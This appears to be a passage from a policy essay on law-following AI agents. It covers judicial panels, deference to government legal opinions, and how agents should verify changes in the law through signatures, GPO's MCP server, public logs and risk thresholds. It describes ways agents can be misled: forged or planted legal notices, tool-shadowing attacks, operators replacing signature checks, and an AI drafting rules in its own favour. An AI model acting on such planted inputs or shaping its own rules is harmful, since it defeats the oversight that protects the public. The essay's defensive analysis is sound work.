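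Single judges were still blocking federal rules in September 2026. A judge in Washington, D.C. blocked a Postal Service rule on mailed ballots while the government was asking the Supreme Court to suspend a similar order from another court. In its *Supplemental Brief in Support of Application for Stay* (2026), the U.S. Postal Service argued that if the Court suspended that order, judges would have to suspend the Washington order too, because the Court's interim orders guide lower courts in similar cases.

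### Three judges drawn at random

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law governing these agents to a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country. They compare this to the three-judge panels that Congress has required for certain election cases. Bills before Congress would create similar panels for suits against the executive branch. *Restoring Judicial Restraint* (Lee, 2025) describes Senator Lee's bill, under which three judges drawn from all district and circuit judges would decide suits seeking to block executive action. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 119-40*, the No Rogue Rulings Act would create a randomly selected panel when states from different judicial circuits sue, with appeals going directly to the Supreme Court. Rogers (2026) reported in July that this bill had passed the House and was before the Senate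 Judiciary Committee.

Panels would prevent some errors. If each judge independently has a probability *p* of getting a question wrong, the probability that at least two of three judges do so is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

When *p* is 10 percent, a panel is wrong 2.8 percent of the time. Real judges read the same briefs and precedents, so their errors are not independent and the true improvement would be smaller. On a question that most judges would get wrong, a panel does worse than one judge. If *p* is 60 percent, the panel is wrong about 65 percent of the time.

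The random draw may matter more than the number of judges, because challengers often sue where they expect a sympathetic judge. If one judge in ten holds an unusual view, a challenger who can choose the judge will find one who holds it, but only 2.8 percent of random three-judge panels will have a majority that does. However, if 20 groups sue separately and each gets a new panel, the chance that at least one panel adopts the unusual view is 1 − 0.972²⁰, or about 43 percent. The proposal would therefore need to assign each legal question to a single panel, whose answer would stand until an appeal.

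Some evidence suggests that higher courts often throw out or suspend single judges' orders. By June 2026, they had thrown out five of the 34 orders from before *CASA* and suspended three more, including one that had become a class-wide order. A suspension does not prove that the judge was wrong, and these figures do not show how orders from panels would have fared.

Panels are also slower. Three judges in different cities have to read the papers, confer and vote, while an agent may need an answer the same day. The existing statute on three-judge courts lets one judge issue a temporary order until the panel can act, but this restores the single judge's power for the days or weeks when it may matter most. Forbidding temporary orders would delay urgent relief. On 1 November 2025 a judge in Rhode Island ordered the government to pay food benefits that a budget shutdown had interrupted, and families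 would have waited longer for that money if a panel had had to convene first.

In 1937 Congress began requiring three-judge courts for most suits to block federal statutes as unconstitutional, but it largely abandoned them in 1976 because of the burden on judges. A similar requirement for disputes about the law governing AI agents could be much more burdensome. Law-following agents would obey ordinary criminal, constitutional and tort law, so almost any case on those subjects could qualify. A workable version would probably reserve panels for orders that would change agents' conduct nationwide.

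### Four cases

Designers could have an agent follow its own reading of the law's text, predict how a court would rule, or defer to its government's official view. In their report on the 2025 workshop, O'Keefe and colleagues call predicting judgments a crucial task for law-following AI. Prediction ties the agent to the courts, which have authority to settle disputes. The table compares the three designs.

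| Case | Follows the text | Predicts courts | Defers to its government |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature validly repeals a ban | Stops enforcing it | Stops enforcing it | Stops enforcing it |
| A president imposes tariffs under a doubtful emergency power | Probably refuses to collect them | Unsure at first, and later expects courts to reject them | Collects them |
| An internal legal opinion contradicts a court | Could side with either | Follows the court | Follows the opinion |
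| The government promises a pardon for an illegal act | Refuses | Refuses, unless it predicts only punishment | Acts if the government also calls the act lawful |

**A valid repeal.** Suppose the alcohol regulator in the grocer's state uses an agent to fine shops that deliver wine to homes. Once the legislature lifts the ban, agents of all three designs stop fining shops for new deliveries. They may differ before then if the governor supports the repeal bill and announces that the ban is no longer law before the legislature has voted. The deferring agent would believe the governor, while the other two would recognise that the ban was still law. Those two could still stop issuing fines if the regulator told them to, because regulators usually have discretion over which violations to pursue.

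In early 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies and imposed tariffs under a 1977 statute that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. A customs agent that followed the statute's text might have refused to collect them from the start. An agent that predicted how courts would rule had some reason to collect, because in 1975 an appeals court had upheld an import surcharge under the same wording in an older statute. In August 2025 seven of eleven appeals judges ruled against the tariffs, but the court put its ruling on hold while the government appealed, and customs officers kept collecting. The Congressional Research Service lists a March 2026 order requiring the government to repay some of these tariffs.

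By that August, an agent could reasonably have predicted that the tariffs would fail in court, but no court order yet forbade collecting them. An agent that refused to collect them would have been acting before the judges did, and the judges had deliberately left the tariffs in place for the time being. Waiting did limited damage because the government can repay money with interest. An agent asked to detain people under a doubtful decree should be much less willing to comply while the courts decide, because no later judgment can give people back the time they lost.

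In 2011 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that a 1961 statute against betting by wire covered only sports. In 2018 it reversed itself and concluded that most of the statute applied to all gambling, although a federal appeals court had limited the statute to sports in 2002. The new opinion put state lotteries that sold tickets online at risk of prosecution. New Hampshire sued and won, and in January 2021 a second appeals court agreed that the statute covered only sports.

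If the Justice Department had asked an AI agent to draft charges against online lotteries, one that deferred to the department's reading of the law would have drafted them, and one that predicted how courts would rule would have declined. An agent that followed the text might also have sided with the department, so following the text does not guarantee independence from the government. The dispute was about whether the words "on any sporting event or contest" limit one clause or several, and the department's 2018 opinion relied heavily on grammar.

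The New Hampshire judgment bound the government in its dealings with the parties, whatever the Office of Legal Counsel thought. Outside those dealings, the government could keep arguing for its own reading. A higher court can also vacate a ruling against the government. Law360's *Justices Vacate 9th Circ. Ruling On Noem's TPS Authority* reports that the Supreme Court vacated an appeals court's decision that a homeland security secretary had lacked the power to cancel an extension of protected status for Venezuelans. Vacating a ruling does not establish that the opposite is correct, so an agent predicting how courts will rule would have to consider the question afresh.

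**A pardon or immunity.** A pardon removes the punishment for a crime but does not make the act lawful, and a US president can grant one only after the act. The promise of a pardon therefore gives a law-following agent no reason to obey an illegal order, though it would sway a badly designed agent that predicted only whether anyone would be punished. The agent should predict whether a court that knew the facts would find the act illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues say the prediction must exclude influences such as bribing a judge or persuading the president to grant a pardon.

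The same reasoning applies to immunity that a legislature grants later. After the September 2001 attacks, telephone companies helped the US government monitor communications without warrants, and in 2008 Congress gave them retroactive immunity from lawsuits. An agent advising one of those companies in 2002 should not have treated the chance of future immunity as a reason to help.

A legislature can sometimes make past acts valid. In August 1861 Congress declared that President Lincoln's earlier military orders were as valid as if it had authorised them in advance. An agent reviewing those orders in September should have treated them as valid, but one asked to carry them out in May could not have relied on approval that Congress might never give.

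Immunity is more dangerous when the wrongdoer is software rather than a person. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner loses their eyesight as a result. The prisoner can sue a human warden even if the state is immune. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner would have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute covers only "persons" and the medical staff would have been deceived.

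### Deference and independence

The argument for deference is strongest where the law is uncertain. Executive Order 14215 rests on the idea that officials with great power should answer to a president whom voters can remove. An agent that rejects its government's reading of the law must use another, which comes partly from training by a company that nobody elected. Participants at the workshop pointed out that developers would have to decide whether an agent reads statutes by their wording or their purpose. If thousands of copies of one model shared a mistaken reading, they could stop a lawful programme that voters had chosen.

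The argument for independence is that governments also interpret the rules meant to restrain them. If an agent treats its government's legal opinion as conclusive, an official can make any order acceptable to it by attaching a memo that says the order is legal. If such an agent had supervised interrogations, it would have applied the 2002 memo every time until the office withdrew it. Some human officials would have objected or resigned, and such objections can lead a government to reconsider.

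Courts have traditionally taken a position between the two, called the presumption of regularity. They assume that officials have acted properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents executive branch conduct since January 2025 that has led courts to depart from this presumption. US military law similarly lets soldiers presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime.

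An agent could follow its government's published interpretation unless a binding judgment had rejected it or no reasonable lawyer could accept it. Publication lets outsiders find flaws in the interpretation. This rule would leave most decisions with elected officials, but a government could still commission a legal memo that made an illegal act look arguable. That risk seems acceptable for tariffs, benefits and permits, where courts can usually correct a mistake. For the use of force, detention and elections, correction may come too late, so an agent should need a stronger legal basis before it acts.

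### When AI systems help write the law

All three designs assume someone other than the agent makes the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) gives examples that weaken this assumption. In 2023, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed an ordinance on water meters that ChatGPT had written. The United Arab Emirates has indicated that it will use AI to draft national laws, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to write regulations with it. Some US federal judges already use AI to research cases and draft opinions.

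Kolt worries that an AI system with influence over the rules that govern it could write them in its own favour. For example, it might draft lenient cryptocurrency rules to make online transactions easier for itself and other agents. Anthropic has already credited several Claude models as contributors to the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour. The constitution is not law, and Anthropic invited the help, but a legislature that asked a model to draft rules for AI agents would create the same conflict of interest.

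Because few companies make leading models, one model might draft a regulation, help a judge review it and power the agent that applies it. An agent that predicts how courts will rule would then partly be predicting its own answers. Its agreement with the judge would be weak evidence that either was right, since the same flaw in the model could have misled both.

Kolt also warns that AI could produce new rules too fast for people to know what the law is. An agent might keep up with a government that changed a rule in the morning, acted under it at noon and restored the old one by evening. Both changes could follow the correct procedure, so an agent that checked only the procedure would accept them and the action taken in between. A legislature could reduce this danger by requiring a minimum period between publishing a rule and applying it, to give people and agents built on other models time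 to read it.

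## What evidence of a legal change an agent should require

An agent that takes orders for an online grocer finds a notice in its operator's database that the legislature has lifted the ban on home delivery of wine. The grocer would profit from the change, and a customer is waiting. To decide whether to deliver, the agent needs to know how likely the notice is to be true and how sure it should be before it acts.

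### How much a notice proves

Suppose that before seeing any notice, the agent thinks there is a 3 percent chance that the legislature has repealed the ban since the agent's training cutoff. Suppose also that a notice appears in the database 90 percent of the time if the ban has been repealed, and that a false notice appears 5 percent of the time if it hasn't, perhaps because someone confused a failed bill with an act or because the operator lied.

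Now imagine 10,000 bans like this one. Legislatures have repealed 300 of them, and 270 of those have a true notice. The other 9,700 are still in force, but 485 of them have a false notice. Only 270 of the 755 notices are true, so the agent should be about 36 percent confident that the ban has gone. If false notices appeared only 0.05 percent of the time, there would be about five of them, and its confidence should be about 98 percent. In general,

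belief = *rt* ÷ (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

where *r* is the prior chance of repeal, *t* is the chance of a notice if the repeal is real, and *f* is the chance of a notice if it is not.

Ensuring that every real repeal produced a notice would help little. If false notices still appeared 5 percent of the time, the agent's confidence would rise only from 36 to 38 percent. Safeguards therefore help mainly by making false notices rarer. How often false notices appear depends on who could place them. If only the grocer edits the database, and a grocer in its position would invent a repeal 30 percent of the time, the same notice should leave the agent less than 9 percent confident.

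### Official publication

The simplest safeguard is for the agent to accept a repeal only from the official publication in which the legislature or government announces its laws. This excludes newspaper errors, failed bills and the operator's own memos. Official publication can also affect whether a law applies at all. Czech customs fined Skoma-Lux, a wine importer, under an EU regulation whose Czech translation was available online but had not yet been published in the EU's Official Journal. In 2007 the EU's Court of Justice held that the regulation could not be enforced against the company. An agent relying on the online translation would have wrongly concluded that it could.

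Since July 2013, the electronic edition of the EU's Official Journal has been the authentic version, and readers can check its electronic signature or seal. But the EU's consolidated texts, which merge an act with its amendments, have no legal effect. An agent that needs the authentic wording therefore has to combine the original act and its amendments itself, and language models have often failed at this task.

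The United States relies more on paper. In slides for a March 2026 meeting, the Congressional Data Task Force (2026), a group of staff from Congress and its agencies, described the paper version of legislative documents as the official one. At the time, GovInfo, the website where the US Government Publishing Office (GPO) publishes federal documents, had the official reports of Supreme Court decisions only up to 2016. An agent that searched those reports would find *Casey* but not *Dobbs*, which overruled it.

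### Digital signatures

A digital signature lets a reader check that a file came from its publisher and that nobody has changed it since. The publisher's software computes a short code from the file's contents and signs that code with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed.

The Government Publishing Office (GPO) digitally signs its PDF files in the name of the Superintendent of Documents. Its policy also requires checksums, which are codes that reveal whether a file has changed. If the tobacco shop's agent checked signatures, it would reject the shop owner's forged act of Congress, because the owner doesn't have GPO's key.

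The agent has to check the signature itself, because a document can display GPO's seal without having a valid signature. GPO warns in its guidance that this may happen when someone makes a new file from a signed one, for example to add comments. Text copied out of a signed file also has no signature. Since language models usually work from extracted text, separate software has to check the original file first.

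That software must also verify that the public key belongs to GPO. It relies on what GPO calls a chain of certificates, in which one organisation vouches for the next. The chain can fail. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and created a certificate for Google's domain that browsers accepted as genuine. Somebody used it to spy on people in Iran.

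The Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act (UELMA) is a model statute on official legal texts in electronic form. By 2017 sixteen US states and the District of Columbia had enacted it, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act*. Publishers must preserve official electronic texts, keep them permanently available to the public, and give users a way to confirm that they are unaltered. Courts then presume that an authenticated text is an accurate copy. The Montana Legislature's *UELMA Summary* (2019) explains that each state that has enacted the statute extends this presumption to the others' texts.

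The presumption concerns only accuracy. Minnesota's version, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, defines legal material to include the state's constitution, statutes and rules "whether or not in effect", so a repealed statute can be authentic. A dishonest operator could therefore mislead an agent without forging anything, by giving it a genuine, correctly signed copy of last year's law. The definition also leaves out court decisions, which can invalidate a rule without changing its text.

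### The Publishing Office's server for AI agents

In January 2026 GPO opened a public preview of a server that lets AI agents search GovInfo and retrieve the text of documents, such as public laws, along with information about them. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data.

The first version of GPO's server offered only basic search and retrieval. GPO promised in *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* that the server would give every model the same response to the same request. An auditor can therefore repeat an agent's request and compare the results, provided the collection has not changed in the meantime. Treating every model the same also means GPO does not have to choose between AI companies.

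The server was still a public preview in July 2026, according to GPO's *Developer Hub*. The *June 2026 Release Notes* covered a release with 106 changes but mentioned no changes to the server. Users must connect their own model to the server, and the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2025) points out that GPO cannot control how well that model interprets what it receives.

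Other companies and programmers offer their own connections to the same documents. Pipeworx describes its *mcp-govinfo* as independent, unofficial and not endorsed by the original provider. cyanheads' *federal-regulations-mcp-server* supplies federal regulations from its own copy, which could fall behind the original. Vinkius passes PDF files to the agent as strings of raw data, and a language model can't verify a signature by reading those.

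Any of these services may be honest and accurate, but an agent that sees only the text a service passes on can't verify it, because GPO's signature covers GPO's complete file and not an extract from it. The agent's software should therefore obtain the complete signed file and check the signature with GPO's public key. This check would detect any change the service made to the file, but the service could still withhold a document or supply an old one.

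### What the Digital Corps pilot found

The best evidence on how much an official server would help comes from a US government pilot about data, not law. In *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues report on work at the U.S. Digital Corps, a government fellowship for early-career technologists. They tested language models on CDC PLACES, which has local health estimates, and USAspending, which tracks federal grants and contracts. They published the results in May 2026 but ran the tests in the summer of 2025, on models that are now old.

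In the first round, ChatGPT and Gemini were asked 40 questions ten times each. Some questions required a figure from the data, such as the percentage of adults with asthma in Miami-Dade County. On these, the models were right 2.1 percent of the time for the health data and never for the spending data. They did far better on questions about how the agencies produced the figures, which ordinary web pages explain.

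Many of the mistakes about health data involved dates. The 2024 edition contained data from 2022, but models asked about 2022 typically looked in the 2022 edition. An agent could similarly confuse the date of a statute with the date it took effect.

In the second round, the researchers tried seven ways of asking six questions about each dataset. Naming the dataset or linking to its documentation did not make ChatGPT reliable. It answered almost perfectly when they pasted in the right data, so its problem was mostly in finding the data.

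For the third round, the team built an MCP server for each dataset and tested Claude Sonnet 4 with and without them. With the servers, Claude answered all ten health questions correctly, and 89.5 percent of its answers about spending were correct on the 19 questions the server was built to handle. Overall accuracy rose from 18 to 95 percent. (The Digital Corps announcement, *USDC Fellows publish report on using AI to access federal open data* (2026), describes this as an improvement "by 95%", which is not the same thing.)

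The servers also made Claude worse at handling questions that needed data the team had not connected, as three spending questions did. Without the servers, Claude sometimes declined to answer such questions, but with them it tried unsuitable tools and often gave wrong answers. The refusal rate was 3.4 percent with the servers, compared with 22 percent for ChatGPT and 80 percent for Gemini in the first round, though the different models may explain some of the difference.

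The wine ban is state law, so an agent connected to GovInfo could make the same mistake by finding no federal ban and concluding that delivery was legal. A legal server should therefore include a clear statement of what it covers.

Mendoza and colleagues recommend a central registry of servers that federal agencies have built and tested. This could help against tool shadowing, an attack in which someone sets up a server whose tools have the same or similar names and descriptions as a trusted server's, so that agents' requests go to the attacker. The report leaves open who should correct a server's errors and who should decide which servers to trust.

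### Independent sources and a public log

A second source can add a great deal if it is independent of the first. In the wine example, one notice with a 5 percent false rate left the agent 36 percent confident. Two such notices from sources that make mistakes independently would raise this to 91 percent. If the second source had copied the first, the agent's confidence should stay at 36 percent. A newspaper and a law firm's website may both have relied on the same mistaken press release, so the agent needs to know where each got its information. Even independent sources do little to reveal an error in the official text if they all reproduce it.

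A public log of changes could reveal a missing law, which neither a signature nor a second source reliably does. Each time the official publisher added or replaced a document, it would add a dated entry containing a code computed from the document and the previous entry. If anyone later removed or altered an entry, the codes after it would no longer match. Independent organisations would keep copies of the log and compare them, so the publisher could not show one agent a different history from everyone else. Web browsers began to rely on similar logs of website certificates after the DigiNotar attack.

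GovInfo already has part of such a log. Its interface can list documents added or modified since a given date, according to GPO's guidance for programmers, and it offers news feeds for new documents. But GPO sometimes suspends update notices while it reprocesses large numbers of files, and a document's modification date is when GovInfo changed its copy, not when the law changed. Since its June 2026 release, GPO's internal system has been able to require approval before staff replace certain documents.

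An easier check is to look for gaps in the numbering of laws. The United States numbers its public laws in order within each Congress, so an agent whose database goes from Public Law 118-49 to 118-51 can tell that one is missing. The text may only be late, but this check would catch an operator who entered every repeal and quietly left out new bans.

A log depends on people watching it. It can't detect a false entry that the official publisher made, and it will miss a court ruling unless somebody connects the ruling to the statute it affects.

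### Delay and human review

An agent that learns of a repeal could wait a fixed period before acting on it. If a public false notice has a 20 percent chance of being exposed each day, only about 4 percent of such notices will survive 14 days. In the wine example, waiting two weeks would raise the agent's confidence from 36 to about 93 percent. But if the false notice is in the grocer's private database, nobody outside will see it, so waiting would not raise the agent's confidence.

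Delay also does harm, which increases with the urgency of the task. A wine lover can wait two weeks, but a patient who needs a newly legal treatment may not be able to. Laws often take effect some time after they are published, and the agent can use this time to check the change without making anyone wait.

Human lawyers can catch problems that no technical check addresses, because confirming that a text is authentic doesn't establish what its words mean or whether they apply to the case at hand. Suppose the act lifting the wine ban is genuine, signed, in the log and two months old, but covers only "licensed retailers". A lawyer can ask whether the grocer's existing licence is enough.

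However, a lawyer who works for the grocer shares some of the grocer's incentives. Independent review costs more and takes longer, and a reviewer who sees hundreds of routine changes a day may start approving them without reading. Human review works best on the few changes that are doubtful, affect many people or could cause serious harm.

### How the stakes set the threshold

Suppose acting would cause harm *A* if the ban is still in force, while refusing would cause harm *B* if it has gone. The agent minimises expected harm by acting only when its confidence in the repeal exceeds

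*A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

The table applies this to the two notices from the wine example.

| Harm from wrongly acting, compared with wrongly refusing | Confidence needed | With 36% confidence | With 98% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third as great | 25% | Act | Act |
| Equal | 50% | Refuse | Act |
| 10 times as great | 91% | Refuse | Act |
| 100 times as great | 99% | Refuse | Refuse |

A wine delivery to an adult might belong in one of the middle rows, and a cigarette sale to a child might belong in the last.

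This calculation resembles the reasoning of the AI henchman, which treats lawbreaking as one downside to weigh among others. But a law-following agent should use it only when it is unsure what the law is, not to decide whether to obey a rule it knows to be in force. The agent should include in *A* the harm to the people the rule protects and to respect for the law, not just its principal's expected fine.

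The agent should also count all the actions that depend on the same belief. If it is 98 percent confident of a repeal and fills 10,000 orders, the risk is a 2 percent chance that all 10,000 are illegal, rather than 200 illegal orders. Checking before the first order is therefore worth much more than it would be for a single sale. If an independent lawyer charged $300 to confirm the repeal, the check would cost three cents an order.

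### Should bans be easier to accept than to lift?

A simpler rule would have the agent accept new prohibitions on weak evidence but drop old ones only on strong evidence. This is appealing because people who want to misuse an agent will usually want it to have fewer restrictions, and because an agent that wrongly refuses a task can often do it later.

Some published rules for AI models already work this way. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude calls for more scrutiny of requests to unlock behaviour than of requests to be more careful. For example, if text in a user's message claims to come from the operator and asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply without knowing who wrote it, since it would follow the same request from a user. Similarly, when OpenAI's systems cannot confidently determine whether a ChatGPT user is an adult, they default to the more restricted version for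 teenagers, which an adult can leave by proving their age.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec required the model to treat instructions inside retrieved documents as information with no authority by default, whether they would loosen or tighten its behaviour. This suits a statute that an agent finds in a search, because the statute's authority comes from the legislature and not from appearing in the search results.

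Instructions to be careful also differ from claims about the law. The grocer can tell its agent not to sell energy drinks to children without proving that a ban exists, because a shop may generally choose not to sell something. But if a housing agency tells its agent that a new statute forbids accepting tenants' objections, and no such statute exists, the agency deprives tenants of a right.

**False prohibitions.** Anyone who gains from an agent's refusal has a reason to invent a ban, and an agent that obeyed every notice of a ban would be easy to shut down. A competitor could plant a web page announcing that grocers may no longer deliver baby formula, and an official could tell a benefits agency's agent that Congress has suspended payments. Weak evidence is especially unreliable here because most conceivable bans do not exist. If the prior chance of a particular new ban is 1 percent and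 notices are as reliable as the grocer's first one, a notice of that ban is true only about 15 percent of the time.

**Refusing long after a repeal.** Until Congress abolished the requirement at the end of 2022, US doctors needed a special federal waiver to prescribe buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction. A pharmacy's agent that demanded very strong evidence of this change might have kept rejecting prescriptions from doctors without a waiver, putting some patients at risk of a fatal overdose. This case could belong in the first row of the table, where the agent needs only 25 percent confidence to act. The harm also grows with every prescription the agent rejects while it waits.

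A legal change can turn a ban into a duty. Swiss law makes it a crime for bank staff to disclose clients' secrets, but since 2017 Swiss banks have had to collect information about many foreign clients' accounts and report it to the Swiss tax authority, which shares it with other countries. A bank's agent that has just learned of this change has no cautious option, because it would break the secrecy law by reporting an account if the news is false, and the new law by not reporting it if the news is true. The agent should use the time before the reporting deadline to get an answer from a lawyer.

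The same legal change can loosen the rules for one party and tighten them for another. When Germany let tenants object by email, landlords' agents could no longer reject an objection because it had no signature. A landlord's agent that classed the amendment as a relaxation would demand strong evidence before accepting it, and would keep rejecting valid objections in the meantime.

U.S. federal agencies must normally publish a new rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, to give people time to comply, but a rule that relieves a restriction can take effect immediately. Although this difference concerns timing rather than proof, it shows that being slow to lift a restriction is not always prudent.

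The unequal standard is therefore a reasonable default for dangerous acts but a poor general rule. A better rule would weigh the harm each mistake would cause for the particular act. If the evidence of a new ban is weak, the agent could pause the affected work where pausing does little harm, ask for confirmation, and resume after a set time if none arrives. If the evidence of a repeal is weak, it could keep refusing but report each refusal to someone who can check whether the ban still applies, so that it doesn't follow an outdated ban indefinitely.

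### A combined design

These safeguards work best together, because each covers some of the others' gaps. A combined design would use training to give the agent a fixed commitment to obey the law, keep the law's content in a record that can change daily, and give control of that record to people who do not give the agent orders. The table shows how this would divide control.

| Part of the design | Who can change it | What the operator can do |
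|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the law, and the basic test for what counts as law | The developer, by retraining the model | Nothing |
| Official legal texts | Legislatures, agencies and courts, through their publishers | Read them and report errors |
| Record of which texts apply, where and when | Independent record keepers | Submit evidence of a change |
| Facts about the business and its customers | The operator | State them, subject to checks |
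| Extra restrictions on the agent | The operator | Add them, and remove its own |

When the legislature lifts the wine ban, its official publisher signs the act and adds it to the public log. A record keeper records that the change starts on 1 September and applies only to licensed retailers. A second keeper reviews the entry independently before both sign it. Software outside the model checks all the signatures and passes the entry to the agent, which confirms the grocer's licence in a public register and starts delivering on 1 September. If the tobacco shop's owner submits a forged act of Congress, the software finds no valid signature and no entry in the log, so the agent keeps refusing to sell to children and reports the forgery.

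For an agent with no outside connection, the operator could import a signed copy of the whole record at regular intervals. Each copy would have an expiry date, after which the agent would treat its information as too old to rely on for high-stakes decisions.

Government agents need an additional separation. For an executive agency's agent, court rulings should reach the record directly from the courts, without passing through the agency or the White House. GPO is part of the legislative branch, but the president appoints its director with the Senate's consent, and an executive branch office edits the *Federal Register*, which publishes presidents' orders and agencies' rules. Publication there is good evidence that the president issued an order, but not that the order is lawful.

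Employing lawyers to record the effect of every relevant judgment, in every jurisdiction, within hours would be expensive, much more so than publishing signed statutes. Small businesses could not pay for this alone, so governments or groups of operators would have to. Checking would delay some lawful work, and disagreements between record keepers would delay more of it.

Central control of the record would also concentrate power. One wrong entry could switch off a rule for every agent that relied on the record, which is what O'Keefe and colleagues feared a single judge might do. Several competing records would reduce this danger, but operators must not be allowed to choose the most permissive one. People would also need a quick way to challenge an entry, with courts having the final word.

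Everyone would still have to trust the developer, which trains the commitment and decides which publishers' keys the software accepts at first. They would have to trust the publishers to protect their secret keys and the record keepers to read the law honestly. They would also have to trust the companies that vouch for the keys and whoever runs the computer. A model relies on other software to check signatures, and an operator that runs the model on its own machines could replace that software with a program that accepts every signature. Those operators would need to be under a legal duty to leave the checks intact, and inspectors would need access to their machines.
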